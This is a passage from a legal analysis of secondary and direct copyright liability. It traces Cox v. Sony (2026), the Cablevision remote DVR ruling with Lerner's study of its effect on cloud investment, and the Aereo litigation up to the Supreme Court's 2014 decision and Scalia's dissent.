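By then the record industry had difficulty reaching BitTorrent users through any software company, so it turned to internet providers. Its agent, MarkMonitor, identified the internet addresses from which people were sharing songs. In 2013 and 2014, the record companies sent one provider, Cox, 163,148 notices about these addresses. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and could end in closing the account. In those two years, it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

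The jury's $1 billion award rested on both contributory and vicarious infringement. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious finding, because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online and Cox earned nothing directly from infringement. It upheld the contributory finding because Cox had known which accounts were repeatedly used to infringe and had kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

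The Supreme Court reversed that too, on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas held for the majority that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had not promoted infringement and had discouraged it to some extent, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. In support, Thomas cited Souter's footnote about companies that fail to prevent infringement.

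The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) attributes the narrow holding to Thomas's view that Congress usually says so in a statute when it wants one party to answer for another's acts, and to his reluctance to go beyond what the Court had already recognised. Ochoa finds the reasoning thin. The ten-page opinion does not discuss the lower courts' decades of decisions on knowledge and material contribution. It cites Ginsburg's *Grokster* opinion for the idea of a "tailored" service, but Ginsburg never used the word and did not say that her two grounds were the only ones.

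Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept a third route to liability, aiding and abetting. Under that doctrine, a court can sometimes infer intent when a person goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. She thought Cox would still win, because a notice identified only a connection. Cox could not tell which member of a household had used it, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served university housing, hospitals or whole regional internet providers with thousands of users.

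Her main objection concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects internet companies from liability only if they have a policy for removing repeat infringers. She wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", since an access provider that no longer faces liability gains little by qualifying for the protection.

#### What Cox changes for designers

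Before *Cox*, a company that could see and stop infringement had good reason to redesign its system to remove both abilities. Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) summarizes the Ninth Circuit's test, under which an online operator was liable if it knew of specific infringing material and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but did not. Under *Cox*, that is no longer enough for contributory liability. A company whose service has real lawful uses can keep an index, receive infringement notices about it and do nothing, provided the company has not encouraged anyone to infringe.

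This restores room for designs that avoid control, but it is more helpful to companies that keep control and decline to use it. Not knowing about infringement is less of an advantage than it was in 2001, and wilful blindness should matter less in these cases. Aimster would probably still lose, given its tutorial and its failure to show any lawful use. StreamCast and Grokster would too, since Thomas used their case as his example of inducement.

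Services still have a reason to give up control, because *Cox* left vicarious liability unchanged. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more. Most courts treat the power to cut off a user as sufficient control, so the outcome will often depend on whether the company profits directly from infringement. Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee. Ochoa thinks some courts will decide differently about services funded by advertising, as Napster's successors were. He also expects copyright owners to argue that knowledge of specific infringing files is evidence of inducement, although a literal reading of *Cox* rules that out.

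His strongest criticism is that the majority treated a service like a product, although Cox, unlike Sony, had a continuing relationship with its customers. Posner thought in 2003 that this difference should matter. Lower courts that agree may look for ways around *Cox*, and Ochoa reports that one has already distinguished it on grounds he considers tenuous. The Supreme Court seems to expect wide effects. On 6 April 2026 it vacated a similar ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider.

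*Cox* also makes the disagreement between Ginsburg and Breyer more important. Whether a service is "tailored" to infringement depends on how much lawful use counts as substantial, and no majority of the Court has decided that. Thomas did not need to decide it in *Cox*, because most internet traffic is plainly lawful. A case about a file-sharing program with 10% lawful use, whose owner had said nothing to encourage infringement, would force the Court to decide.

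The Congressional Research Service says the ruling will make it harder to win suits against the makers of generative AI tools when people use those tools to make material that copies existing works. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), by the law firm Knobbe Martens, also lists generative AI among the services the decision may affect.

That help is limited to secondary liability. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) suggests that attention may now shift to direct liability, which the decision did not change. An AI service that produces a picture or a page of text on its own computers is more exposed to such a claim than Cox was, because a copyright owner can argue that the company, not the user, made the copy. Direct infringement does not require intent, so a company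 that lost that argument could not rely on *Cox*.

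## Cablevision's remote DVR: one stored copy for each subscriber

*Cox* concerned only secondary liability. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, film studios and television networks tried to hold the cable company Cablevision directly liable for copies and transmissions made by its own machines. Cablevision wanted to let subscribers record programmes on hard drives at its facility instead of on a box at home. Its system stored a separate recording for every subscriber who asked for one, even if thousands chose the same programme. A federal appeals court accepted this design in 2008, and Aereo later relied on the ruling.

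### From the cable to the subscriber's disk

A digital video recorder, or DVR, stores programmes on a hard drive so that people can watch them later. Cablevision, which operated mainly around New York, already supplied DVRs for subscribers' homes. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2008) explained that every home needed its own expensive drive and that repairs meant disruptive house calls. In March 2006 the company announced a Remote Storage DVR, which would keep all the drives in one place. Next TV quoted Comcast's chief operating officer as saying that this would give cable companies "a tremendous competitive advantage versus satellite".

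Judge John Walker (2008), in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc*, described how the system worked:

1. Cablevision gathered its channels into a single stream of data and split the stream in two. One stream went to subscribers live, as before.
2. The other went to a router, which reformatted the data. The router's buffer, a temporary store in memory, held no more than 1.2 seconds of programming at a time.
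3. The data then entered the "ingest buffer" of a server, which held no more than 0.1 seconds of each channel. The server checked whether any subscriber had asked to record the programme.
4. If nobody had, new data simply replaced the old. If somebody had, the server moved the data through another buffer and onto a portion of a hard disk reserved for that subscriber. It did this separately for each subscriber who had asked.
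5. To watch the recording, the subscriber picked it from an on-screen list. The server sent that subscriber's own copy down the cable to the subscriber's box.

A subscriber who tuned in late could not record the part of the programme that had already aired, because the system kept only what subscribers had asked it to record.

Storage needs therefore grew with the number of subscribers who recorded a programme. Manuel quotes a Cablevision engineer who said that if 1,000 customers recorded the same episode of *Desperate Housewives*, the system would make 1,000 copies. If 100,000 subscribers recorded the same 2-gigabyte programme, their copies would take up 200,000 gigabytes, while a single shared copy would take up 2 gigabytes.

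But 100,000 home DVRs would also use 200 terabytes to record that programme. Cablevision's design was wasteful only compared with video on demand, where an operator can send one stored copy of a film to everyone who orders it.

### Evidence that the law shaped the design

The best evidence comes from Cablevision's opponents, who asked the Supreme Court to review the case after they lost. In Cable News Network's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008), they argued that the duplicate copies had no technological purpose and existed "only to support Cablevision's legal theory". They cited internal engineering specifications that described the service as a "VOD network" (video on demand). They also said that in 2004 Cablevision had indicated it would license everything on the service. By the time Cablevision announced the service, it had renamed it Remote Storage DVR and said it needed no licences.

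The studios were arguing their case, and they did not quote any lawyer telling engineers to store separate copies. But Cablevision's stated reasons for the service, cheaper equipment and fewer house calls, explain why it wanted the drives in one building, not why it stored a separate copy for each subscriber. Its lawyers pointed out that video recorders and home DVRs also leave each customer with a copy, a resemblance that would matter much more to a lawyer than to an engineer. Legal advice probably determined this part of the design, though the evidence is circumstantial.

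Anyone advising Cablevision would have had to consider three earlier cases:

- *Columbia Pictures v. Redd Horne* (1984) concerned a video shop with private viewing booths. A customer chose a film, and an employee at the front of the shop played the tape on a machine connected to the booth. The Third Circuit found that the shop was performing the films publicly, and stressed that it showed the same copy repeatedly to different customers.
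- *On Command v. Columbia Pictures* (1991) concerned a hotel system. A guest chose a film by remote control, and a player in a central bank sent it to the room. Other guests could not watch that film until it finished. A California trial court still called this a public performance, because the company had a commercial relationship with its viewers.
- In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that a repair company made a copy of a program by loading it into a computer's memory.

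Unlike the shop in *Redd Horne*, Cablevision's system kept a separate recording for each subscriber and played it without an employee's help. The short buffers helped distinguish the case from *MAI*, but they also had an ordinary engineering purpose, since the router used its buffer to reformat the data. No design could avoid the reasoning in *On Command*, because Cablevision's viewers were paying customers too.

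None of these cases involved a remote recorder, so Cablevision had to predict how a court would treat one. Aereo could start from a decision that had already approved such a device.

### Three disagreements between Chin and the Second Circuit

The studios and networks sued in May 2006, before the service launched. In March 2007 Judge Chin, who would later dissent in the Aereo case, ruled for them on every claim and barred Cablevision from running the service without licences. On 4 August 2008 a three-judge Second Circuit panel unanimously reversed him. Nobody disputed the important facts, so the two courts disagreed only about the law.

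#### Whether the buffers held copies

Cablevision filled the first two buffers itself, whether or not anyone wanted a recording. If the data in them counted as copies, Cablevision had made those copies. The data counted as copies only if the programmes were "fixed" in the buffers for a period of "more than transitory duration".

Chin focused on whether the system could reproduce a programme from the buffers, which it plainly could. He also noted that together, over time, the buffers reproduced all of Cablevision's programming. He relied on *MAI* and on a 2001 report in which the Copyright Office treated data as fixed unless it vanished too quickly for anyone to copy it.

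Walker thought this made the words about duration redundant. He read the definition as requiring both that an object hold the work and that it do so for long enough. The buffers met the first requirement, because every second of a programme passed through them, but failed the second, because the system automatically overwrote all data within 1.2 seconds. The judges in *MAI* had not discussed duration, and Walker assumed that the program in such cases had stayed in memory for at least several minutes.

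He did not set a time limit and called the question "necessarily fact-specific". An engineer could learn from his opinion that 1.2 seconds was short enough and several minutes probably too long, but would have to guess about anything in between.

#### Who made the recordings

The recordings on the hard disks clearly lasted long enough to be copies. Chin held that Cablevision made them, "albeit at the customer's request", because it owned and maintained the equipment, chose the channels and had a continuing relationship with its customers. He compared the company to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors.

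Walker looked instead for the volitional conduct, the deliberate act that causes a copy. This test came from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a California court refused to hold an internet provider directly liable for copies its computer made automatically when a customer posted something. Chin had treated *Netcom* as a rule for the internet, but Walker thought it applied to copying in general.

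He found two deliberate acts. Cablevision had built and was running a system whose only purpose was to make copies, and a customer had ordered it to copy a particular programme. With an ordinary video recorder, he wrote, the person who presses the button makes the copy, and he did not think Cablevision's system was different enough to change that. He compared Cablevision to a shop that charges customers to use its photocopier, rather than to the course-pack shop, where an employee had operated the machine.

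Cable News Network and the other plaintiffs objected that this rule let companies escape direct liability by "replacing human employees with computers". That is a fair description of the rule's effect. Cablevision replied that the opposite rule would also make cable and satellite companies direct infringers for the 27 million DVRs they had already put in people's homes. Like Cablevision, those companies owned the machines and supplied the programmes.

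Walker left some room for a different result. He noted that Cablevision chose the channels but had no control over which programmes they showed, whereas it chose each title in its video-on-demand service. He also declined to decide whether a company could contribute so much to someone else's copying that it became directly liable.

#### Who could receive each transmission

The Transmit Clause of the Copyright Act defines when sending a performance to viewers counts as public. It covers transmissions to the public even if people receive them in separate places and at different times. Chin thought it covered Cablevision, which would send the same programme to many subscribers whenever they chose to watch. He also followed *On Command* in giving weight to the commercial relationship between Cablevision and its subscribers.

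Walker read the clause's reference to people "capable of receiving the performance" to mean that a court must look at the potential audience of each transmission separately. Cablevision made each playback from one subscriber's recording and sent it only to that subscriber, so each playback had an audience of one and was not public. Chin had counted everyone who might watch the same programme. Walker objected that this would make every transmission public, because the potential audience for any programme is the general public.

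The plaintiffs suggested counting everyone who received the original performance from a network such as HBO. Walker answered with the example of a man who records a programme in his den and later sends it to the television in his bedroom. Under their theory, he would be performing it publicly because HBO had sent the same programme to other people.

The separate recordings mattered because Cablevision could have sent a shared recording to any subscriber. Walker found support for this in *Redd Horne*, though he admitted that neither the judges in that case nor the treatise they quoted had explained why using the same copy mattered. He distinguished *On Command* because the hotel system could send a film from one tape to any guest. He also rejected the trial court's reasoning in that case, because Congress had not limited the clause to commercial transmissions or made all commercial transmissions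 public.

He added that copyright owners could still sue over the copying that made a transmission possible. That option was of limited use against Cablevision, because he had just held that Cablevision did not make the copies.

Supporters of the ruling thought it made sense to treat a remote recorder like one at home. They argued, according to an essay on SCOTUSblog, that it would be absurd for liability to depend on the length of the cord between the recorder and the television. Eric Goldman, in *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, welcomed the equal treatment but thought the court had overridden "a lot of adverse precedent" to reach it.

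Terry Hart argued on the blog Copyhype (2013) that Walker had overlooked a third reading. A court could count everyone to whom one company transmits a work, but not the audiences of unrelated companies. The man with the bedroom television would then not be liable, but Cablevision's playbacks would be public. Hart also cited a 1967 House committee report on an earlier version of the bill. The committee had written about images "stored in an information system" that individual members of the public could call up at different times. Walker had questioned how much weight that report deserved, but said it was consistent with his reading.

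Hart's reading fits the words "at different times" better than Walker's. But it could make an online storage service liable for playing the same song back to many customers who had each uploaded their own copy. A court that adopted it would need some other way to protect such services.

### What the ruling left open

Both sides had narrowed the case by agreement. The plaintiffs claimed only direct infringement, so the judges could not consider whether Cablevision was secondarily liable for its subscribers' copying, and Cablevision agreed not to raise a fair use defence. The plaintiffs said they had limited their claims because they objected to Cablevision's own conduct. Cablevision said the plaintiffs had no choice, because recording a programme to watch later was fair use under *Sony*, so Cablevision had no infringement to assist.

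These agreements affected the reasoning as well as the result. Walker was more comfortable taking a narrow view of direct liability because, he wrote, contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection". *Cox* has since greatly reduced that protection.

Near the end of the opinion, Walker warned that the holding "does not generally permit content delivery networks to avoid all copyright liability" by giving each subscriber a unique copy. He said that claims for unauthorised reproduction or contributory infringement might still succeed. But he kept his reasoning about public performance, so a company that expected to defeat the other claims could still rely on unique copies.

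Cablevision already paid the networks for licences to carry the channels live, and the networks were trying to collect an additional fee. Walker's analysis of the audience did not depend on the existing payments.

In their petition, the plaintiffs called the decision a "blueprint for clever intermediaries". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2009.

### Remote recorders in France and Germany

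European courts were considering similar services at about the same time. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, describe a French service, Wizzgo, which launched in May 2008 and let users record broadcast programmes online. Wizzgo argued that its copies were temporary and that each was a private copy for one user. A Paris court rejected both arguments in a series of rulings that year and ordered Wizzgo to pay more than €440,000, and the service shut down.

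Two German services, Shift.tv and Save.tv, stored programmes in server space dedicated to each customer, much as Cablevision did. In 2011 a Dresden court held that Save.tv's users made the recordings, because they started an automatic process. Walker had reached the same conclusion about Cablevision's customers. But German law also gave broadcasters a right over retransmission, and the Federal Court of Justice had said in 2009 that a service could infringe it by sending broadcast signals simultaneously to many customers. So even though its users made the recordings, Save.tv still needed a licence from the broadcaster RTL, which it could not get.

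### Lerner's study of cloud investment

Cloud computing companies store files or run programs for customers on remote computers. Some of their investors had reason to worry about copyright, because record companies had sued Napster's investors personally. Those investors settled in 2006 and 2007, for a nine-figure total by one estimate. Cablevision's victory suggested that a company would not be directly liable merely because customers used its servers to copy films or music.

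Josh Lerner, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried to measure the ruling's effect in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud* (2011). He collected data on venture capital investments in 243 cloud companies. He compared the ten quarters before the ruling with the ten starting with the quarter of the ruling, in both the United States and the European Union, where the ruling did not apply. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to cancel out trends that affect both places.

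| Average venture investment in cloud companies per quarter | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| European Union | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |

Lerner based his main estimate on cloud companies' share of venture investment in information technology, which rose 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the European Union. He converted that difference into about $730 million of extra American investment over two and a half years. His other models gave figures of up to $1.3 billion. As a check, he ran the same test on internet companies in general and found no such increase.

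The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies with an interest in the result, commissioned the study and presented the findings as evidence that legal certainty about liability encourages investment. *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011), a sympathetic Techdirt article, still asked whether the ruling had caused the increase or merely coincided with it.

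The exact figures are open to doubt because the main analysis has only 40 observations, one per quarter for each region, and European investment was so small that a few deals could change the comparison. When Lerner added companies that offer software, hardware or platforms "as a service", the effect was no longer statistically significant. He said this was to be expected because those companies rarely handle other people's copyrighted material, but the result still depends heavily on which companies are included.

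The estimated effect of $730 million is larger than the whole increase in American cloud investment, which rose by $53.7 million a quarter, or $537 million over the ten quarters. This is possible because total investment in information technology was shrinking. Lerner's model implies that without the ruling, cloud investment would have fallen to about $112 million a quarter. The estimate needs careful reading because nobody observed that fall, and the period after the ruling began just as the financial crisis worsened.

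Lerner returned to the subject with Greg Rafert in 2015 and found some stronger evidence. CCIA again provided funding, as did Harvard and a research network in Toulouse. Shares in 25 publicly traded American companies with cloud businesses beat the market by 1.2% to 1.4% over the day of the ruling and the day after, a period so short that few other explanations fit. Lerner and Rafert also found a significant increase in investment in companies that rent out storage and computing power, which customers can use for copyrighted files, but not in companies that supply finished software. The effect was larger in the three states of the Second Circuit, where the ruling was binding.

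The new paper repeated the range of $728 million to $1.3 billion, but now attributed it to the French and German rulings as well as Cablevision's victory. The evidence from those two countries is weak. The paper reported that the rulings reduced investment in French and German cloud companies relative to the rest of the European Union. But its database shows no venture investment in such companies in either country before the rulings and a little by 2010, so investment there rose, but more slowly than elsewhere.

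The share prices and the pattern across types of company make it fairly believable that the ruling encouraged some investment, but how much is very uncertain. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they did not measure what the ruling cost copyright owners or whether it discouraged new creative work, so their results cannot show whether the public was better off.

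## Aereo: one antenna for each viewer

Cablevision had licences for the channels its customers recorded, but Aereo had none and wanted to show broadcast channels live. It therefore gave each viewer a separate antenna as well as a separate recording like Cablevision's. Aereo lost in the Supreme Court and was bankrupt within five months.

### How the system matched the Cablevision opinion

Aereo's customers paid a monthly fee, logged in to its website and chose a programme from a guide. If the programme was already on air, they could press "Watch" or "Record". Judge Alison Nathan (2012), in *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*, described what happened next:

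1. A server assigned the customer one of the small antennas in Aereo's building and tuned it to the right channel. Nobody else could use that antenna until the customer had finished.
2. A device called a transcoder converted the signal into a form that could travel over the internet.
3. A server saved the programme on a hard disk, in a folder reserved for that customer.
4. Once the disk held six or seven seconds of the programme, the server began streaming it to the customer from the saved copy.

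Aereo kept the copy if the customer chose "Record" and deleted it after viewing if they chose "Watch". If 10,000 customers watched the Super Bowl, Aereo needed 10,000 antennas and made 10,000 copies. Each circuit board held about 80 antennas, so that one programme required about 125 boards.

Nobody in the case disputed that Aereo had designed the system around the Cablevision ruling. Nathan compared several of its features with sentences from Judge Walker's opinion. The first three rows below come from her comparison, and the last two draw on the appeals judges' opinions in *WNET, Thirteen v. Aereo, Inc.*

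| Part of Aereo's system | Words in the Cablevision opinion |
|---|---|
| A copy of the programme in the customer's own folder | Cablevision saved each recording on part of a disk "allocated to that customer" |
| A stream that always came from the saved copy, a few seconds behind the broadcast | Cablevision sent a programme to one subscriber "using a copy made by that subscriber" |
| One customer for each stream | Only "the single subscriber" who had made the copy could receive the playback |
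| One customer for each antenna at any moment | "[A]ny factor that limits the potential audience of a transmission is relevant" |
| A notice that pressing "Watch" would start a recording | The customer made the copy by "ordering that system to produce a copy" |

The delay let Aereo argue that it was playing back a recording, as Cablevision did, rather than relaying a broadcast. The copies also let customers pause and rewind a programme that was still on air.

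Aereo's separate antennas went further than the Cablevision ruling required. Cablevision had made all its customers' recordings from one stream of data. Aereo made each recording from its own antenna's signal, so the recordings had only the broadcast in common. The antennas also gave Aereo a second defence. If a judge decided that the copies were only a step in relaying the signal, Aereo could still argue that each customer was renting an antenna, much like one on the customer's own roof.

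Aereo also stayed where the Cablevision ruling was binding. At first it accepted only subscribers living in New York City. Judge Chin noted in his dissent that it did not offer channels from New Jersey, although its antennas could receive them. New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, and Aereo feared a lawsuit there.

### Whether the antennas worked separately

The broadcasters sued in March 2012 and asked Judge Nathan to stop Aereo from showing programmes while they were still on air. The only important factual dispute was whether Aereo's thousands of metal loops worked together as one large antenna. If they did, Aereo was running a shared antenna, as the early cable companies had.

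The broadcasters' expert, John Volakis, pointed out that very small antennas receive poorly unless the signal is strong. He thought that loops packed so closely together picked up the signal as "one continuous piece of metal", with help from the metal parts around them. He reported three tests, and Aereo's experts, Dr. Pozar and Dr. Horowitz, objected to each of them:

- Volakis switched on one loop and found an electromagnetic field around its inactive neighbours too. Aereo's experts said this came from a computer simulation that had the antennas in the wrong positions, and Volakis could not reproduce it exactly when questioned.
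- He altered the metal on a board and saw no change in reception, which he thought would have changed if the antennas worked separately. Aereo's experts drew the opposite conclusion, that nearby metal did not affect an antenna because it worked alone.
- He covered about half of the loops with material that absorbs radio waves, and the signal at an uncovered loop fell sharply. Aereo's experts said the material was so large and so close that it would have disturbed the uncovered loop as well.

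They also said that Volakis had pointed the boards the wrong way and that several of his tests had no single antenna for comparison.

Pozar did test a single antenna, and it received far more signal than it needed to produce a picture. Volakis objected that a metal plate on the test board had helped. But the signal measured at Aereo's building was 1,000 times stronger than reliable reception required, and Volakis had accepted that a strong enough signal would make up for an antenna's small size. The location evidently mattered, since the antennas were in Brooklyn and the signals came from the top of the Empire State Building, according to Steptoe's *Parties Submit Dueling Proposed Findings of Fact and Law*.

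Nathan found that each antenna worked independently. The way the broadcasters ran their case contributed to this finding. They did not call Volakis to testify at the hearing, and they asked to run destructive tests on a board only as the exchange of evidence was closing. They did not contest the finding on appeal.

Chin later made a simpler objection that did not depend on physics. Most customers got a randomly chosen antenna each time they used the service, so he thought that Aereo had "a shared pool of antennas" and that calling them individual was a fiction.

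### The New York rulings of 2012 and 2013

In July 2012 Nathan refused to stop the service. She wrote that the broadcasters would probably have won without the Cablevision ruling, but that she had to follow it.

The broadcasters argued that the Cablevision ruling covered only programmes that people watched after the broadcast had ended. Nathan found nothing about this in Walker's reasoning, and thought the line would produce strange results. If a customer started watching a five-hour Academy Awards broadcast one minute before it ended, the performance would be public despite a delay of nearly five hours. A half-hour comedy started one minute after it ended would be a private performance, though the delay was only 31 minutes. The broadcasters conceded that their line was not "completely principled" but said it was at least clear.

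Nathan accepted that Aereo would hurt the broadcasters. Cable companies were paying billions of dollars to carry broadcast stations and would resist paying if Aereo could use the same programmes free. Aereo had only 3,500 users at the time of the hearing, but it had started the year with 100. But an order against Aereo would probably have ended its business. Nathan rejected Aereo's broadest argument, that any stored copy makes a transmission private. Because digital data is easy to copy, accepting that argument would have left almost nothing of the public performance right.

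The Second Circuit upheld her decision on 1 April 2013, by two votes to one. Judge Christopher Droney took four principles from the Cablevision ruling:

- A court looks at who can receive each individual transmission.
- It does not add private transmissions together just because they carry the same programme.
- It does add them together if they come from the same copy.
- Anything that limits the potential audience of a transmission counts.

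Aereo satisfied all four. The broadcasters argued that Cablevision had a licence for live television and Aereo did not. Droney answered that this difference was irrelevant, because a company needs a licence only if its performances are public. He added that if Cablevision's licence for live channels had also covered playback, Cablevision would have had no reason to store separate copies.

Droney acknowledged that Aereo had probably given up a more efficient system to avoid liability, but he thought Cablevision had done the same, and that many online music services stored a separate copy of each song for each customer for the same reason. In his view, Aereo's ability to offer nearly live television this way was "an argument that Cablevision was wrongly decided", but not a reason to treat Aereo differently. One panel of appeals judges cannot overrule another, so he could not act on that argument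 even if he agreed with it.

Chin, whose decision in the Cablevision case the Second Circuit had reversed, thought that *WNET, Thirteen v. Aereo, Inc* was different because Cablevision's recorder was an optional extra for people who already received the channels lawfully, while Aereo made copies in order to send out channels it had no right to send. He also relied on the ordinary meaning of the Transmit Clause, which covers transmissions to the public "by means of any device or process", and he counted thousands of antennas as a device. He did not see how anyone could call it private if Aereo showed the Super Bowl to 50,000 paying strangers. He warned that the majority had given other companies a "blueprint" for avoiding licences.

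Cablevision filed a brief supporting the broadcasters, even though Aereo relied on Cablevision's own court victory. As a cable company, Cablevision paid for the stations it carried and had little to gain from a competitor that paid nothing.

In July 2013 the full Second Circuit declined to rehear the case, with two judges dissenting. By then a federal judge in California had already refused to follow the Cablevision decision and ruled against BarryDriller, a similar service, so the same design was lawful in New York and unlawful in Los Angeles.

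### The Supreme Court's comparison with cable

The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit by six votes to three on 25 June 2014. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, provides the text of the opinions. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, asked whether Aereo performed the programmes and, if so, whether it did so publicly.

On the first question, he looked back to the early cable companies of the 1960s, which put antennas on hills and ran cables to homes that could not get a good picture. In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), the Court held that such a company did not perform the programmes, because it only gave viewers a better antenna than they could put up themselves. In *Teleprompter v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1974), it reached the same conclusion about a company that carried signals from hundreds of miles away.

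Congress rejected both decisions in the Copyright Act of 1976, in three ways:

- It defined performing a film or programme as showing its images or making its sounds audible, so that broadcasters, cable companies and viewers all perform.
- It added the Transmit Clause, which brought cable companies' transmissions within the public performance right.
- It created a statutory licence, now section 111 of the Act. A cable system may carry broadcast programmes without negotiating with their owners if it meets certain conditions and pays fees set by a formula.

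Breyer concluded that Aereo performed because it closely resembled the companies Congress had in mind. Aereo used its own equipment, in a central building, to bring broadcasts to paying customers almost as they aired. It compared its equipment to a home antenna and recorder, but the Court had used that comparison in *Fortnightly*, and Congress had rejected the result.

He acknowledged one real difference. A cable system sent all its channels all the time, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a customer chose a programme. But cable customers also chose what to watch, by turning a knob, and he thought clicking on a website was much the same. He did not think the difference could change the result, because it was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike".

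On the second question, he assumed for the sake of argument that each stream was a separate performance. But he wrote that a company can transmit a programme to the public through many separate streams, just as a person can send one message to many friends in separate e-mails. The Act covers people who receive a performance "at different times", which would make little sense if only one act of sending counted. The personal copies did not help Aereo either, because making them was just part of the "process" by which it reached its customers.

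Breyer asked why any of this engineering should matter, given what Congress was trying to do. He reasoned that customers would not care whether the picture came from one large antenna or a small one of their own, and that if Aereo was right, any cable company could install the same equipment and stop paying. He was interpreting the Act by its purpose, but he also tried to show that its words allowed his reading.

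#### What the majority left open

Cloud storage companies had warned the Court that a ruling against Aereo could make them liable whenever customers played back their own files. Breyer called the holding limited. He compared a storage service to a valet, who returns cars to their owners, rather than a dealer, who sells cars to the public. A company that sends people works they already own or possess does not perform to the public. He did not decide how the law applies to a service whose customers pay mainly for something other than the works, such as storage.

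He also declined to rule on remote recorders like Cablevision's, and said that in other cases a user's role in choosing the content might affect who was performing. The decision did not even cover Aereo's recordings for later viewing, because the broadcasters had sought an order only about watching programmes during the broadcast.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have ruled for Aereo on the first question without reaching the second. Like Walker in the Cablevision case, he based direct liability on volitional conduct, which he said had to be aimed at the copyrighted work. When a system is automatic, whether its operator meets that test usually depends on who chooses the content. Netflix chooses the films it offers, so it performs them, while a copy shop leaves the choice to its customers. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that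 gives its customers a library card, because it helped them obtain whatever was on air but they decided what to watch.

Every federal appeals court that had considered direct liability for an automated service had adopted this rule. Scalia accused the majority of replacing it with "guilt by resemblance" and objected that Breyer gave no criterion for deciding when a service resembles cable television closely enough.

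Scalia considered three possible tests. If the test was live television, Aereo could keep all its equipment and make customers wait until a programme ended, so a one-hour show that began at 7 p.m. would be available from 8. If the test was storing broadcasts at a customer's request, it would cover the remote recorders that Breyer claimed to leave undecided. The government had suggested a third test, whether a service was an integrated system that relied on equipment its subscribers shared, but that would cover internet providers. Without any of these tests, judges would have to consider all the circumstances of each case, and Scalia predicted years of uncertainty.

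Justice Scalia, in dissent, shared the majority's evident feeling that Aereo's conduct ought not to be allowed. But the broadcasters still had claims for secondary liability and for unlawful copying, which the lower courts had not decided. If those claims failed, he wrote, Aereo had found a loophole. Good lawyers are supposed to find loopholes, in his view, and closing them is a job for Congress. He recalled that the Court had come within one vote of banning the video recorder in *Sony*, after the industry had predicted disaster much as the broadcasters now did.

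### Testing the two opinions

Breyer's best argument is that Congress had already considered how a company's antenna compared with a viewer's, and had decided that the company should pay. This gave him a reason, independent of his own sense of fairness, to treat Aereo like a cable system. Resemblance alone is usually a weak argument, because most products resemble several others. Aereo resembled a cable system, but as Droney had said, it also resembled a rooftop antenna, a recorder and a Slingbox (a device that sends television from a home to its owner's phone or laptop).

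Breyer's opinion is less convincing as a guide to other cases. Annemarie Bridy, in the law review article *Aereo* (2015), called it a "doctrinally unsatisfying shortcut" that avoided the Cablevision decision. His account of the word "public" is hard to reconcile with that decision. If separate streams of the same programme together make one public performance, Cablevision's playbacks would seem to do so too. A remote recorder might still be lawful because its customers do the performing, or because they already have a right to the programmes, but Walker's view that each playback has an audience of one would be very hard to defend.

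Nine years earlier, in *Grokster*, Breyer had defended the *Sony* test because developers could use it to determine before launch whether they were safe. His *Aereo* opinion gives them much less guidance. Scalia quoted Breyer's *Grokster* opinion against him, for the idea that a company does not itself copy by making a technology that permits unlawful copying.

Scalia's rule is clearer but easy to design around. A cable company could send each channel only when a customer selected it. Scalia would then have to say that the company had stopped performing, even though Congress had rewritten the Act largely to make cable companies pay. He could reply that cable companies also choose which distant stations and extra channels to carry, as he thought they were already doing by 1974. But a company that carried only local stations, as the one in *Fortnightly* did, would still not be performing under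 his rule.

The other claims he mentioned were also weaker than he implied. Aereo could be secondarily liable only if someone else infringed. If its customers were performing, they were performing for themselves at home, which is private and lawful. The copying claims would have had to overcome *Sony*, which held that recording a free broadcast to watch later is fair use. Aereo might have defeated these claims too, and then only Congress could have acted.

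David Post, a law professor, had co-written a brief for Aereo that Scalia cited. He preferred the dissent's reasoning but was not entirely surprised or very discouraged by the result.

The point about a forced delay was borne out in October 2014, when Nathan issued an order against Aereo that covered only programmes still on air. She postponed a decision on later viewing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Aereo blocked from real-time TV rebroadcasts* (2014). The broadcasters had proposed the same distinction in 2012, but she found it arbitrary then.

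But Scalia's example also supports Breyer's approach. Aereo's customers would have noticed if they had to wait for a football match to end before watching it. The antennas and personal copies changed the legal argument without making the service worse, whereas a forced delay would have removed the main thing Aereo sold, live television. Under Breyer's approach, a company can still design around the ruling, but it may have to give customers a different product.

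### Aereo's claim to be a cable system

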